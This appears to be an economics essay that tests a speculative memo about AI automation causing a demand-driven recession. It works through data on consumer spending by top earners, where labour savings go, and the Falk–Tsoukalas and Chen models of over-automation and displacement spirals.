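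### How much the top earners spend

Citrini's claim that the top 10% of earners account for more than half of consumer spending appears to come from Zandi's work. In early 2025 he estimated that this group, households earning about $250,000 or more, accounted for 49.7% of spending, the highest share since at least 1989, as Fox Business' *America's wealthiest households driving nearly half of consumer spending* reported. His estimate for the second quarter of 2025 was 49.2%, according to Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025). Moody's later changed its method to take better account of taxes, which lowered the 2025 figure to 45.8%, according to a Bloomberg article in Advisor Perspectives (2026). All three estimates are below Citrini's "more than 50%."

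Zandi estimates household spending rather than observing it directly. Horwich (2026) explains in *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* that Moody's uses Federal Reserve data on wealth and financial flows to estimate how much each income group saves. It then subtracts this from the group's disposable income and treats what is left as spending, so any error in estimated income or saving becomes an error in spending. Zandi told Bloomberg that he trusted the upward trend more than the level.

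The main alternative is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey, which asks households what they spend. In that survey, the top tenth of households account for less than a quarter of total spending.

| Estimate | Method | Top 10% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citrini | No source given | More than 50% | About 65% |
| Moody's, revised | Income minus estimated saving | 45.8% (2025) | About 60% (early 2026) |
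| Dallas Fed | Moody's method, adjusted for taxes | – | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) |
| Survey scaled up to the national accounts | Reported spending plus estimates for missing items | 25.7% (2023) | 39–42% (2017–2021) |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics survey | Reported spending | 22.9% (2024) | 39% (2025) |

The Dallas estimate comes from Hoham and Yang's *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*. The scaled-up figure for the top fifth is from *A Distributional Approach to U.S. Personal Consumption Expenditures* (2024), and the one for the top tenth is from Horwich's review.

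The survey almost certainly understates what rich households spend, because they are the least willing to answer questions about money. Hoham and Yang found that the top fifth receive about 47% of income in the survey, compared with 60% in a Federal Reserve survey that covers rich households better. The survey also captures less than 60% of the consumer spending in the national accounts.

The Moody's figure, by contrast, looks too high. The economist Antoine Levy pointed out that people with high incomes save a larger share of their income, so their share of spending should be smaller than their share of after-tax income. Equitable Growth's *U.S. income data for 2024* puts the top tenth's share of disposable income at 36%. To account for 45.8% of spending, they would have to spend 27% more of each dollar of disposable income than the average household. In official figures for 2017 that Gindelsky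 presented, the top fifth received 47.8% of disposable income but accounted for only 40.9% of consumption. The Moody's figure is still possible, because disposable income excludes gains on stocks, and rich households can sell stocks to pay for spending. But a figure between the two estimates seems more likely than either.

Chen puts the top fifth's share of consumer spending at 47–65%, with 59% as his central value. He attributes the lower end to the government's spending survey, but that survey gives 39%. The 47% matches the top fifth's share of *income* in the survey, so he may have confused the two. He calculates from his range that a 10% loss of income in the top fifth would reduce total consumption by 4.7–6.5%. His formula assumes that households cut their spending by the same percentage as their income falls, without drawing on savings. If the top fifth's share were 39% and those households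 cut their spending by only 5%, total consumption would fall by about 2%.

If Citrini's 2% of white-collar workers are all in the top fifth and stop spending entirely, consumer spending falls by 3% using Moody's latest figure, but by just under 2% using the survey's.

### Wages and wealth

Zandi estimates that the top tenth account for a large and rising share of consumer spending. He attributes the rise to the wealth effect, meaning that people spend more when their stocks and houses gain value. According to Pringle, the top fifth hold almost 90% of the stocks and mutual funds that American households own. Equitable Growth reports that the top tenth's income from interest and dividends grew by nearly 4% a year between 2019 and 2024. By contrast, the next 40% of households, those between the middle and the top tenth, get the vast majority of their income from wages.

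The product manager's $180,000 salary would put her in the top fifth of households in the government survey, where the cutoff was about $160,600 in 2025. But she would need a partner who earned at least $70,000 to reach the $250,000 cutoff for Zandi's top tenth. Many white-collar workers likewise earn good salaries but are not wealthy. The figure for the top tenth therefore overstates how much spending depends on the salaries that AI threatens in the memo.

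Hoham and Yang tested how such concentration affects the economy by comparing two versions of a model of household saving and spending, one using American data from 2022 and the other using data from 1998, when spending was less concentrated. In one test unemployment rose from 4% to 6%, and in another the return on assets fell from 4% to zero. In the 2022 version, the rise in unemployment reduced total consumption slightly less than in the 1998 version, while the fall in returns reduced it slightly more, because the biggest spenders live partly on their assets. Both shocks were mild and temporary, and the model included unemployment benefits, so a permanent loss of well-paid work could do more damage than the model predicts.

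Citrini Research's earlier memo, *After the Trump Bump*, made a similar point. It argued that the main threat to the economy was a fall in asset prices, because so much wealth and spending belonged to the top 10%. In the 2028 scenario, share prices rise until October 2026, so the wealth effect at first supports spending by the households on which Citrini's argument depends. Shares then stay roughly flat for most of a year and crash only in November 2027. By then the recession is at least two quarters old, so the crash can deepen it but can't have caused it.

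## Where the money saved on wages goes

When a company cuts its wage bill, somebody else receives the money, so total spending falls only if the new recipients spend less of it than the workers did. In Citrini Research's example, a company that spent $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Of the $30 million cut from wages, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the company saves the other $15 million. Citrini doesn't say what happens to this saving, but the company must either keep it as profit or pass it on to customers through lower prices.

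If the employees would have spent 85 cents of each dollar, the rate that Chen uses, the wage cut removes $25.5 million of consumer spending. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) reported an objection from the economist Guy Berger that savings on labour turn into profits, lower prices, investment or tax revenue. He is right, but some of these lead to much more new spending than others.

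### What the AI supplier buys

An AI supplier spends its revenue on staff, electricity and above all computing, which requires data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a typical 200-megawatt AI campus at about $8.2 billion. About two-thirds of that pays for chips and other IT equipment, and the rest for property and power infrastructure. If the supplier in Citrini's example spent its whole $15 million on such campuses, about $10 million would go to IT equipment and $5 million to property and power infrastructure.

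The $5 million mostly becomes income for American builders, electricians and landowners, while much of the $10 million goes abroad. The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to US growth in the third quarter of 2026 as imports of computers and chips subtracted. He suggested that buying equipment, unlike building data centres and power stations, may do little to stimulate further spending at home.

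Most of what US companies pay for AI stays in the country. James Knightley of the bank ING put US imports of computer services, which include foreign AI subscriptions, at an annual rate of only $19 billion in the second quarter of 2026, slightly less than exports. The money goes abroad mainly when AI suppliers and data-centre owners buy imported hardware.

Machines spend nothing on discretionary goods, as Citrini says, but the companies that run them are among the biggest spenders in the country. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made over $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, up from roughly $97 billion five years earlier. Forecasts for 2026 exceed $800 billion, which would be more than the cash their businesses generate, so they also have to raise money from outside. For now, money that moves from payrolls to these companies is very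 unlikely to go unspent.

The remark does point to a change in which businesses make the sales. A restaurant in Manhattan can't replace its lost lunch customers with orders from a data centre in North Dakota. Consumer businesses can do badly even while total spending holds up, and their employees may live far from the new construction sites.

### What happens to the profit

If the company keeps its $15 million as profit, the government collects $3.15 million at the 21% federal corporate tax rate but loses the income and payroll taxes on $30 million of wages. The company can invest the remaining $11.85 million, use it to repay debt, hold it as cash, or pay it to shareholders through dividends or share buybacks.

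Chen cites estimates that people spend 30 to 40 cents of each dollar of capital income. Shareholders can also spend more when a company keeps its profit, because their shares gain value. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute gives the standard estimate that an extra dollar of stock wealth raises consumption by about two cents. Shares gain much more than one year's profit when investors expect higher profits to last. At a share price of 30 times annual profit, which Bivens considers slightly above the long-run average, an extra dollar of profit every year adds $30 to the company's value. Shareholders would then spend about 60 cents more each year.

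By this reasoning, owners might spend considerably more of their gains than the usual estimates imply. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) relies on a similar wealth effect to argue that spending would hold up even if people lost their jobs for good. But only people with substantial wealth can keep spending without a job. The effect also depends on the whole stock market, and in the memo AI companies gain while software firms, payment companies and lenders lose heavily. By June 2028 the S&P 500 has fallen by more than a third, so the wealth effect is reducing consumption.

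Shareholders save whatever they don't spend, and saving reduces demand only if nobody borrows the money to buy something else. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, data-centre developers now raise money from banks, private credit funds and infrastructure funds. A shareholder who puts a dividend into such a fund indirectly pays for a data centre. Demand falls when people want to save more than companies want to invest, as on the island when spending on ovens stayed at $20.

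The table shows how much new spending in the United States the $30 million could produce in the first round, ignoring taxes. It assumes that the AI supplier spends its $15 million on data centres, that owners spend 35 cents of each dollar they receive, and that customers spend 85 cents of each dollar they save.

| Use of the company's $15 million | All equipment made in the US | All equipment imported |
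|---|---|---|
| Paid to owners | $20.25 million | $10.25 million |
| Passed on to customers through lower prices | $27.75 million | $17.75 million |

The employees would have spent $25.5 million. The new spending matches this only if the company cuts its prices and more than three-quarters of the equipment comes from American factories. When the equipment comes from abroad, the comparison slightly overstates the shortfall, because the employees would have bought some imports too. If the company invested its $15 million at home instead of paying it to owners, the amounts in that row would rise by $9.75 million.

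### A ten-point fall in the labour share

For the economy as a whole, let output be 100 and let the labour share fall from 56% to 46%, as in the memo. Workers again consume 85 cents of each dollar and owners 35 cents. At first, consumption is

0.85 × 56 + 0.35 × 44 = 63.

After the shift, if output hasn't changed yet, it is

0.85 × 46 + 0.35 × 54 = 58.

Consumption has fallen by 5. Investment, government purchases and net exports made up the remaining 37. If their total rises by 5, output stays at 100, and the country produces fewer consumer goods and more of other things.

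If they stay at 37, firms can sell only 95 and cut production to match. Incomes drop by 5, and because people now consume 58 cents of the average dollar, consumption falls by another 2.9. The next fall is 1.7 and the one after that 1.0. Output settles at about 88, where

0.58 × 88.1 + 37 = 88.1.

A 12% loss of output would be three times as large as the fall of 2007–2009. But it would be a one-time loss, as on the island. Each drop is only 58% of the previous one, so the decline ends unless firms automate again and the labour share falls further.

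The figure of 88 is also somewhat too low, because foreign producers would bear part of the loss. If Americans spent 10 cents of each consumption dollar on imports, output would settle near 91.

Chen's simulations use 15 cents for owners instead of 35. Consumption then falls from 54.2 to 47.2, a drop of 7 rather than 5. If other spending stays at 45.8, output settles at about 87. The result is almost the same as with 35 cents because owners who spend little also make the later rounds smaller. The lower rate makes the initial drop larger, but it can't turn a stable economy into one that collapses. It also puts initial consumption at 54% of output, well below the US share of 68%, while 35 cents gives a closer 63%.

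### AI investment compared with the gap

Under the 35-cent assumption, other spending would have to rise by 5% of GDP. AI investment is the obvious candidate. Flight's rebuttal for Citadel Securities put it at $650 billion, or 2% of GDP, in February 2026. The $800 billion that forecasters expect from the five big companies this year would be about 2.5% of the same GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad.

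Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the whole US buildout will cost an average of 3.6% of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032. Relative to the economy, that is more than the country spent on its canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms. Not all of this spending is additional, because companies were already investing heavily in AI before 2025. If all the equipment came from abroad, only about 1.2% of GDP would go to American builders and power companies.

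The comparison looks better for the critics if we consider how fast the gap opens. In the memo, the labour share falls ten points over four years, so the gap widens by about 1.25% of GDP a year. Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* estimates that AI investment added roughly 1.3 percentage points to real growth over three quarters, or about 1.7 points at an annual rate. Growth at that pace would more than fill the gap if it lasted four years and the money stayed in the country. But AI investment would then have risen by about 7% of GDP, nearly double Van Nieuwerburgh's projected average. Chinn's figures also suggest that imports cancel much of the effect.

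AI investment can also displace other investment. In the third quarter of 2026, spending on computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while residential investment shrank at a rate of 3.3%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributed the decline to data centres displacing home building. Consumer spending grew at a rate of 3.8% in the same quarter, so AI investment wasn't yet offsetting a fall in consumption.

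Citrini's numbers for AI investment are surprisingly low. In the memo, the largest data-centre companies are still spending $150–200 billion a quarter as the economy weakens in 2027. That is $600–800 billion a year, no more than forecasters expect the five companies to spend in 2026. So AI investment in the scenario stops growing just when it would have to replace lost consumption, which helps to explain the recession. But these numbers are hard to reconcile with Citrini's statement that every dollar saved on headcount went into AI. Ten per cent of US GDP is more than $3 trillion a year, and $800 billion is only about a quarter of that. Either most of the lost labour income went somewhere else, as half of it does in the example of the $100 million company, or AI suppliers received it and didn't invest it.

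### The case for lower prices

Critics of the note emphasize prices more than investment. Flight argues that when AI lowers costs, companies cut their prices, earn wider margins or both. Lower prices let people buy more with the same income, and wider margins give companies more to invest. He also points out that owners spend some of their income, though a smaller share than workers do. Albrecht calls prices the "natural brake" that Citrini claims is missing, because buyers want more of a service when it gets cheaper.

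The journalist Josh Barro (2026), in *Good Things Are Good*, imagines a married couple, both nurses, who keep their jobs throughout Citrini's crisis. AI agents find them cheaper insurance and holidays, and the couple save 2–3% on a house because they no longer need a buyer's agent. With the savings, they might renovate their home, replace their car sooner or send their children to summer camp for six weeks instead of three. This spending creates work in businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

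Barro applies the same reasoning to companies. If competition wipes out DoorDash's margins, diners, drivers and restaurant owners share what DoorDash loses. If firms replace expensive software with cheap AI, their profits improve and they can hire. He doubts that AI companies could capture most of the gains, since customers in the memo adopt AI because it saves them so much money. He accepts that lawyers and radiologists may lack the skills for the new jobs, but he thinks the benefits of higher productivity would outweigh the costs of the transition.

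The economist Brad DeLong shared Barro's essay as the best of the "calm down" responses he had seen, and called the step from good news to a slump "a conjuring trick, not an argument". Noah Smith was less dismissive. On Noahpinion, he described two "vaguely plausible" ways an AI boom in services could crash the economy, one of them a financial crisis caused by failing business models, but he considered neither very likely.

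Barro is right that much of what Citrini counts as a loss is also somebody's gain. On a $500,000 house, a fall in the buyer's commission from 2.5% to 1% costs the agent $7,500 and saves the buyer $7,500. Total spending falls only if the buyer spends less of it than the agent would have. A buyer who is a nurse, for example, may spend nearly as much. Spending would probably still fall somewhat, because people respond more strongly to a lasting loss than to a gain of the same size, and an agent who loses income on one sale expects to lose it on later ones too.

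To estimate how lower prices affect the whole economy, suppose again that wages fall from 56 to 46, but that companies pass on the entire saving. Profits then stay at 44, and goods that used to cost 100 now cost 90. Workers receive 46 out of 90, which is 51% of income rather than 46%. The gap shrinks from 5% of output to about 2.4%, and if the other kinds of spending buy the same quantity of goods as before, output settles near 94 instead of 88. Lower prices halve the problem but don't remove it, because owners also benefit from them and spend a smaller share of their gains than workers do.

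A labour share of 46% already reflects any price cuts, so anyone who accepts that figure must accept the full gap too. Barro's real disagreement with Citrini is therefore over whether the share would fall so far in an economy where competition is destroying profits everywhere. At unchanged output, a drop from 56% to 46% means workers as a group lose 18% of their pay. Employment in the memo falls by only about 6%, so unless those who lost their jobs had earned around three times the average, those still in work must earn less as well. Citrini says that real wages fell for both white-collar and blue-collar workers during most of 2026. In that world, Barro's nurses might have no extra money to spend, but Citrini doesn't explain why cheap AI would reduce nurses' pay.

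### Limits to the price argument

Albrecht's brake works best in a single market. If legal advice becomes cheaper and everyone's income stays the same, people will buy more of it. But when incomes across the economy fall along with prices, people can buy more only if prices fall further. Chen gives three reasons why prices might not fall that far.

Companies with few competitors may keep the savings as profit. This is a reasonable concern in general, but it doesn't defend Citrini's scenario well, because companies in that scenario often compete on price. For example, one large company gets a 30% discount from its software supplier, and new delivery apps pass 90–95% of the delivery fee to drivers. The AI suppliers might have more market power. They can't charge more than the savings they offer, but they could charge nearly that much if customers had no good alternative.

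Debts are fixed in dollars. A family that takes home $6,000 a month and pays $2,000 on its mortgage has $4,000 left. If its pay and the prices of everything it buys both fall by 10%, its real wage hasn't changed. But after the mortgage payment it has $3,400, which buys only what $3,780 used to buy, so the family has to cut its purchases by about 5.5%. Whoever owns the loan can buy more with the same $2,000, but probably won't increase their consumption by as much as the family cuts its own.

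Some of the largest household expenses may not get cheaper at all. Chen names housing, health care and education. AI can't do the work of Barro's nurses, so their jobs are protected, but hospitals must still pay them, which keeps the price of nursing care from falling much. A family that loses a salary of $180,000 gets little help from cheaper software if most of its budget goes to a mortgage, childcare and health insurance.

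Prices could still fall, but these limits make it unlikely that lower prices would offset all the lost demand if wages fell as quickly as in the memo. Chen says price cuts would help most where competition is strong, and Citrini describes strong competition in most of the industries it covers.

### Whether a slump needs near-total automation

Near-total replacement of labour is one of Flight's five conditions for a lasting slump. The table shows whether a lasting slump requires that much replacement. It uses the same spending rates as before, 85 cents of each dollar for workers and 35 cents for owners, and starts from a labour share of 56%.

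| New labour share | Fall in consumption at unchanged output | Output if other spending stays at 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1.5 | 96 |
| 46% | 5 | 88 |
| 28% | 14 | 73 |
| 0% | 28 | 57 |

Flight's condition is much too strong. Output would fall by 4% if workers lost only about a twentieth of their pay and no other spending replaced what they cut. Near-total automation would produce a far worse downturn than the memo's recession.

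Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, reach a similar result with a complete economic model. Workers in the model spend everything they earn. Owners value wealth for its own sake and save a larger part of their income as they get richer. AI then allows firms to automate more tasks, which raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%. If the central bank holds the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) constant, the owners' consumption and total investment together stay at 40. Since workers spend all their pay, output must settle where 43% of it equals 40:

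40 ÷ 0.43 = 93.

Output falls by 7%, although the economy could produce 10% more than before with the new technology and enough investment. Total pay drops from 60 to 53, while the owners' income stays at 40. Each firm automates to increase its profits, but the lost sales cancel the gain for owners as a group. Fornaro and Wolf call this a "paradox of productivity".

Investment doesn't prevent a slump in this model because two effects cancel out. Automation makes machines more useful, which encourages firms to buy them, but weak sales discourage firms from expanding. The exact balance comes from the model's mathematical form and needn't hold in reality, where AI investment has been growing quickly. The model also leaves out foreign trade. Fornaro and Wolf say they aren't predicting a slump. When the central bank in their model keeps everyone employed, the same advance in AI produces a boom,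 led at first by investment, and workers eventually consume more than they did before.

So a slump doesn't require most of Flight's conditions to hold in full. The speed of adoption and the supply of computing power affect how far and how fast the labour share falls, but a moderate fall is enough if governments and investors don't respond. Flight comes closer to this elsewhere in his rebuttal, where he writes that a lasting fall in demand would require redistribution to keep failing and investment opportunities to dry up at the same time. That is still slightly too strong, because demand could fall short even if companies kept finding new uses for AI and invested more in it every year, as long as that investment grew more slowly than the gap left by lost wages.

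## Why firms might keep automating while sales fall

The declines in output calculated so far all end, because each drop in spending is smaller than the last. In Citrini Research's displacement spiral, the decline continues with "no natural brake" because companies respond to lost sales by automating further. Citrini contrasts this with an ordinary recession, which tends to correct itself. After a building boom, for example, construction slows and interest rates fall, which eventually revives building. In Citrini's account, a downturn caused by AI has no such turning point, because AI keeps getting better and cheaper however bad sales become.

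### AI spending as a replacement for payroll

Citrini argues that companies can keep increasing their AI budgets while sales fall because they fund them with the wages they no longer pay. The company in the earlier example quadruples its AI budget to $20 million, while its combined spending on staff and AI falls from $105 million to $90 million. If it started with sales of $120 million, it could lose a tenth of them and still make more profit than before.

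This can't go on indefinitely, because payroll can't fall below zero. Suppose the company cuts payroll by 30% every year and spends half the saving on AI. Its AI budget grows by $15 million in the first year, $10.5 million in the second and $7.4 million in the third, but never reaches $55 million. Weak sales also leave less work to automate. A call centre with a fifth fewer callers needs less AI as well as fewer people. Citrini counts the AI spending that firms add when they replace workers, but not the AI spending they cut when they have fewer customers.

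The memo's main example is ServiceNow, a software company that charges for each employee who uses its products. Its large customers lay off 15% of their staff and cancel 15% of their licences. In October 2026 ServiceNow announces it will lay off 15% of its own workforce, and spends the savings on the kind of AI that is undercutting it. Citrini calls each company's response rational and the collective result "catastrophic".

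Albrecht objects that a story about one company can't show what will happen to a whole economy, since ServiceNow's lost revenue is also a saving for its customers. He accepts that panics and downward spirals sometimes occur, but he thinks other forces normally dampen a shock. He argues that anyone who predicts a spiral must explain specifically why those forces would fail, and he thinks Citrini never does.

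### The Falk–Tsoukalas model

Falk and Tsoukalas offer a partial explanation in *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026). They argue that companies can automate too much even if all of them foresee the lost sales. Each company keeps all the savings from its own layoffs, but most of the sales those layoffs destroy would have gone to its competitors. Economists call this loss to competitors a demand externality.

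The model has *N* identical firms that sell to the same customers. All of them decide once, at the same time, what share *a* of their jobs to give to AI. The decision depends on three other quantities:

- The saving per job is *s* = *w* − *c*, where *w* is a worker's pay and *c* is the cost of AI that does the same work.
- The demand loss per job is *ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*. Displaced workers recover a part *η* of their old pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a part *λ* of their income on the sector's products.
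- The integration cost depends on *k*. Firms start with the jobs that are easiest to automate, and converting the next one costs *k* × *a*, so the cost rises steadily.

Falk and Tsoukalas illustrate the model with *w* = 1, *c* = 0.3, *λ* = 0.5, *η* = 0.3 and *k* = 1. If 1 stands for $100,000, a worker earns $100,000 and the AI costs $30,000, so the firm saves $70,000. The displaced worker replaces $30,000 of the lost income, leaving a $70,000 shortfall. The worker would have spent half of that $70,000 on the sector's products, so the sector loses $35,000 of sales.

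With 100 firms, the firm that automated the job loses only $350 of those sales. It keeps automating until the next job would cost $69,650 to convert, when it has automated 69.65% of its jobs. But the firms as a group lose the full $35,000 for each job automated. They would make the most profit if they all stopped after automating 35% of their jobs, when the next would cost $35,000 to convert.

The general solution follows the same reasoning. A firm that automates one more job gains

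*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *ka*,

while all the firms together gain only

*s* − *ℓ* − *ka*.

Each expression falls as *a* rises, and profit is highest where it reaches zero. So

- the share that firms choose is (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*
- the share that is best for their joint profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

and the gap between the two is *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*. If either formula gives a result below 0 or above 1, the share is 0 or 1.

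More competition widens the gap, because each firm then bears a smaller share of the loss it causes. The table uses the same example. Its last column compares the firms' extra profit with the most they could have gained from automation.

| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Part of the possible gain that firms obtain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 100% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 75% |
| 7 | 65% | 27% |
| 100 | 69.7% | 2% |
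| Very many | 70% | 0% |

With very many firms, the whole gain disappears. The next table shows why, using averages for every job in the sector, automated or not.

| Average per job | 35% automated | 70% automated |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on wages after paying for AI | $24,500 | $49,000 |
| Lost sales | −$12,250 | −$24,500 |
| Integration cost | −$6,125 | −$24,500 |
| Change in profit | +$6,125 | $0 |
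| Workers' income, originally $100,000 | $75,500 | $51,000 |

Raising automation from 35% to 70% makes workers much poorer without any gain to owners. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore call the excess automation pure waste rather than a transfer from workers to owners.

The gain is exactly zero in this example only because *ℓ* is half of *s*. If displaced workers recovered 60% of their pay, firms would still automate 70% of jobs and would gain $10,500 per job, compared with $12,500 at the best share of 50%. If the workers recovered nothing, firms would end up $10,500 per job worse off than if nobody had automated. The damage depends heavily on what people earn after a layoff. The product manager in the memo recovers 25% of her salary.

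A firm that held back on its own would still lose the sales that its competitors' layoffs destroy, and it would also give up its own savings. An agreement among some of the firms would help only partly. If half of them formed a pact to maximise their joint profit, its members would automate 52.5% of their jobs while the others stayed at about 70%. Each member would earn more by leaving, and the pact would be hard to enforce because firms can't see how far their competitors have automated. Of the remedies that Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only an automation tax closes the gap completely.

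### What the model leaves out

The model explains why firms would not stop automating when sales fall, but Citrini's loop also requires falling sales to make firms automate further. Total sales don't appear in the formula for the share firms choose to automate. A firm whose competitors dismiss half their staff earns less, but its best choice is still 70%. The model also ends after that single decision.

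A firm that can save $70,000 by automating a job will want to do so whether business is good or bad. Weak sales would therefore cause extra automation only if firms had left such savings unused while times were good. That is plausible, since managers may put off painful layoffs until profits fall. But a recession would then only bring forward layoffs that were already worthwhile, and the effect would end once firms had made them. It could continue only if AI kept making more jobs worth automating, in which case improving technology would be causing more of the layoffs than weak sales were.

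Output doesn't fall in the basic model either. The AI does exactly the work the employee did, and firms sell everything they produce, but their revenue falls because prices do. Customers who work in other sectors get the same goods for less money, a benefit the profit figures leave out. The sector's workers are still worse off, because their income falls by a larger percentage than prices do.

The basic model also leaves out most of what happens to the money saved on wages. When firms automate 70% of jobs, they spend an average of $21,000 per job on AI and $24,500 on integration. In the model, none of this comes back to the sector as sales, and owners spend none of their profits there. In reality, the engineers who install the AI and the AI supplier's staff would spend some of their pay in the sector.

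Another weak point is the assumption that workers spend half their income on the products of the sector that employs them. ServiceNow's employees don't buy business software with their salaries. If *λ* were close to zero for software companies, they would lose almost nothing from one another's layoffs, and restaurants and shops would lose the sales instead. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many sectors would show a larger problem for this reason. The problem would also be harder to detect, because the companies that automate would be in different industries from those that lose profits.

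Very cheap AI can even remove the conflict between a firm's interest and that of firms as a group. If integration costs nothing, every firm automates all its jobs, and their joint profit falls only if the saving per job is smaller than the lost sales. In that case the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, where each makes the sensible choice for itself and all end up worse off. But Citrini's own example doesn't meet this condition. An AI agent that costs $200 a month replaces the product manager on $180,000, so her employer saves $177,600 a year, while her income drops by $135,000. Even if she would have spent all of that on the sector's products, the firms together would still gain $42,600 a year.

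Something similar happens in the worked example as integration gets cheaper. If *k* falls from $100,000 to $70,000, firms automate every job, although automating half would maximize their joint profit, so the gap widens from 35 to 50 percentage points. If *k* falls to $35,000, automating every job also maximizes joint profit, and the gap closes. Workers are then worse off than ever, but the firms could not raise their joint profit by automating less.

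Someone who also cares about workers would automate a smaller share. In the worked example, a 30% weight on workers' income and 70% on profits lowers the best share from 35% to 5%. That is 65 percentage points below the 70% that very many firms would choose. The sales that firms take from one another account for 35 of those points, and concern for workers for the other 30.

Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that falling profits during mass layoffs would be a sign of the trap. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so the fall would be hard to explain otherwise. They would look for it first in industries with many competitors, such as customer support, rather than among dominant technology companies. They write that the test requires more displacement than had occurred by the time of their paper, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly. The memo's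 early layoffs bring record profits, so they look more like ordinary cost-cutting than the trap.

### Better AI, lower wages and spending by owners

Falk and Tsoukalas then relax several of their assumptions. Over-automation survives each change, but some of the changes also introduce a brake.

Spending by owners barely changes how much firms automate. If owners spend 35 cents of each dollar of profit on the sector's products, 100 firms automate 69.5% of their jobs instead of 69.7%. Owners' spending doesn't make up for the lost sales either, because the firms have automated so much that almost all of their extra profit is gone, and owners have little more to spend. This answers critics who expect owners to replace the workers as customers, but only in cases where automation has wiped out the profit gain. If workers recovered 60% of their pay, owners would have at least $10,500 more per job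 to spend.

As displaced workers compete for jobs, wages drop and firms save less by automating. In a numerical example with seven firms, pay falls by half a per cent for each per cent of jobs automated. Firms then automate 44% of jobs, compared with 65% when wages don't fall. The share that would maximize their joint profit drops from 35% to 26%, so the gap between the two shrinks from 30 percentage points to 18. Lower wages therefore limit automation, but they also leave people who keep their jobs with less to spend.

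If AI produces more per job than a worker does, each firm has an extra reason to automate, because doing so can take customers from its competitors. When all firms do this, none gains market share, so the extra automation is wasted from their point of view. But buyers get more goods for their money, and Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their welfare measure understates this benefit.

The case of more productive AI is also the best test of Citrini's loop, because in this case total sales affect how much firms automate. Weak sales make firms automate less, the opposite of what the memo describes, because taking a customer from a competitor is worth less when customers spend less. Suppose AI produces 10% more than a worker, there are very many firms, and customers other than the sector's own workers spend $100,000 per job. With the other values as before, firms automate 81% of jobs. If those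 customers cut their spending by a quarter, the share falls to 79%, so weaker sales reduce automation only slightly.

Falk and Tsoukalas find that over-automation usually remains even when firms can leave the market as profits fall, and that easy entry can make it worse by dividing the market among more firms. They discuss other forms of competition, such as price undercutting, only informally.

### Chen's model of the spiral

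Chen's stress test builds in the response that Falk and Tsoukalas leave out. Layoffs reduce demand, weak demand squeezes profit margins, and the squeeze speeds up the next layoffs. The strength of this feedback is a single number, *β*. In the other direction, AI creates new tasks for people, which Chen calls reinstatement. Depending on how fast AI improves and spreads, and how quickly new tasks appear, the economy is in one of three regimes:

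- New tasks keep up with displacement, and there is no crisis.
- Displacement outpaces new tasks, but the feedback weakens with each round and the labour share settles at a lower level.
- The feedback strengthens with each round and displacement becomes explosive.

Chen starts from a labour share of 56% and assumes that AI capability grows by 5%, 20% or 40% a year, in scenarios he calls baseline, rapid and extreme. Adoption rises gradually to a ceiling of 80%. He set the rate at which new tasks for workers appear so that they roughly balance displacement at 5% growth, as they have in the past, but fall behind at 20%. He therefore built the baseline's mild outcome into the model.

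The value of *β* matters most for Citrini's argument. Chen sets it at 0.30 to match how quickly the labour share fell in past periods of rapid automation. But the labour share might have fallen quickly then simply because machines improved quickly. To measure the self-reinforcing feedback, one would have to show that companies with weaker sales automated more than similar companies with stronger sales. Chen classes this feedback as speculative. He notes that without it, and assuming gradual adoption and no special role for high earners' spending, his model gives results close to those of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add only about 0.7–1.6% to GDP over a decade.

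His wage data can show only whether AI holds down wages, which is an earlier step in the argument than whether weak sales lead to more AI. He scored 22 broad groups of occupations for their exposure to AI and compared their wage growth. Between 2019 and 2023, wages grew by 6.5 percentage points less for each additional unit of exposure. But the gap was already 3.9 points in 2015–2019, before generative AI. The remaining 2.7 points could easily be due to chance in such a small sample, and employment growth had no clear relation to exposure.

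### Checking Chen's results

Chen reports that in the rapid scenario without government intervention, the labour share falls by 20–40% and consumption by 5–12% over ten years. His spending rates, 85 cents of each dollar for workers and 15 cents for owners, can be used to check whether the two declines are consistent.

| Labour share | Consumption as a share of output | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
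| 56% (start) | 54% | – |
| 45% (a fifth lower) | 46% | −14% |
| 34% (two-fifths lower) | 39% | −29% |
| 0% | 15% | −72% |

Output must grow by roughly 11–24% over the decade for consumption to fall by only 5–12%. The rapid scenario is therefore a period of growth in which households get less of what the economy produces. It would resemble the recession in the memo only if output fell first and recovered later.

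Elsewhere Chen writes that, without a policy response, the labour share in the rapid scenario collapses "toward zero". At his spending rates, that would cut consumption's share of output by almost three-quarters. Both descriptions can be right only if the collapse takes much longer than ten years.

Chen's extreme scenario falls below his own threshold for explosive displacement, although he presents it as an example of the explosive regime. With *β* at 0.30, workers spending 85 cents of each dollar, and his value of 0.15 for how strongly AI progress displaces labour, his formula puts the threshold at AI growth of about 44% a year. In the scenario, AI grows by 40% a year. The threshold would be even higher with a realistic spending rate for owners, as he acknowledges. The formula therefore doesn't explain the collapse in his simulation, which may well follow from his other assumptions about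 adoption and new tasks.

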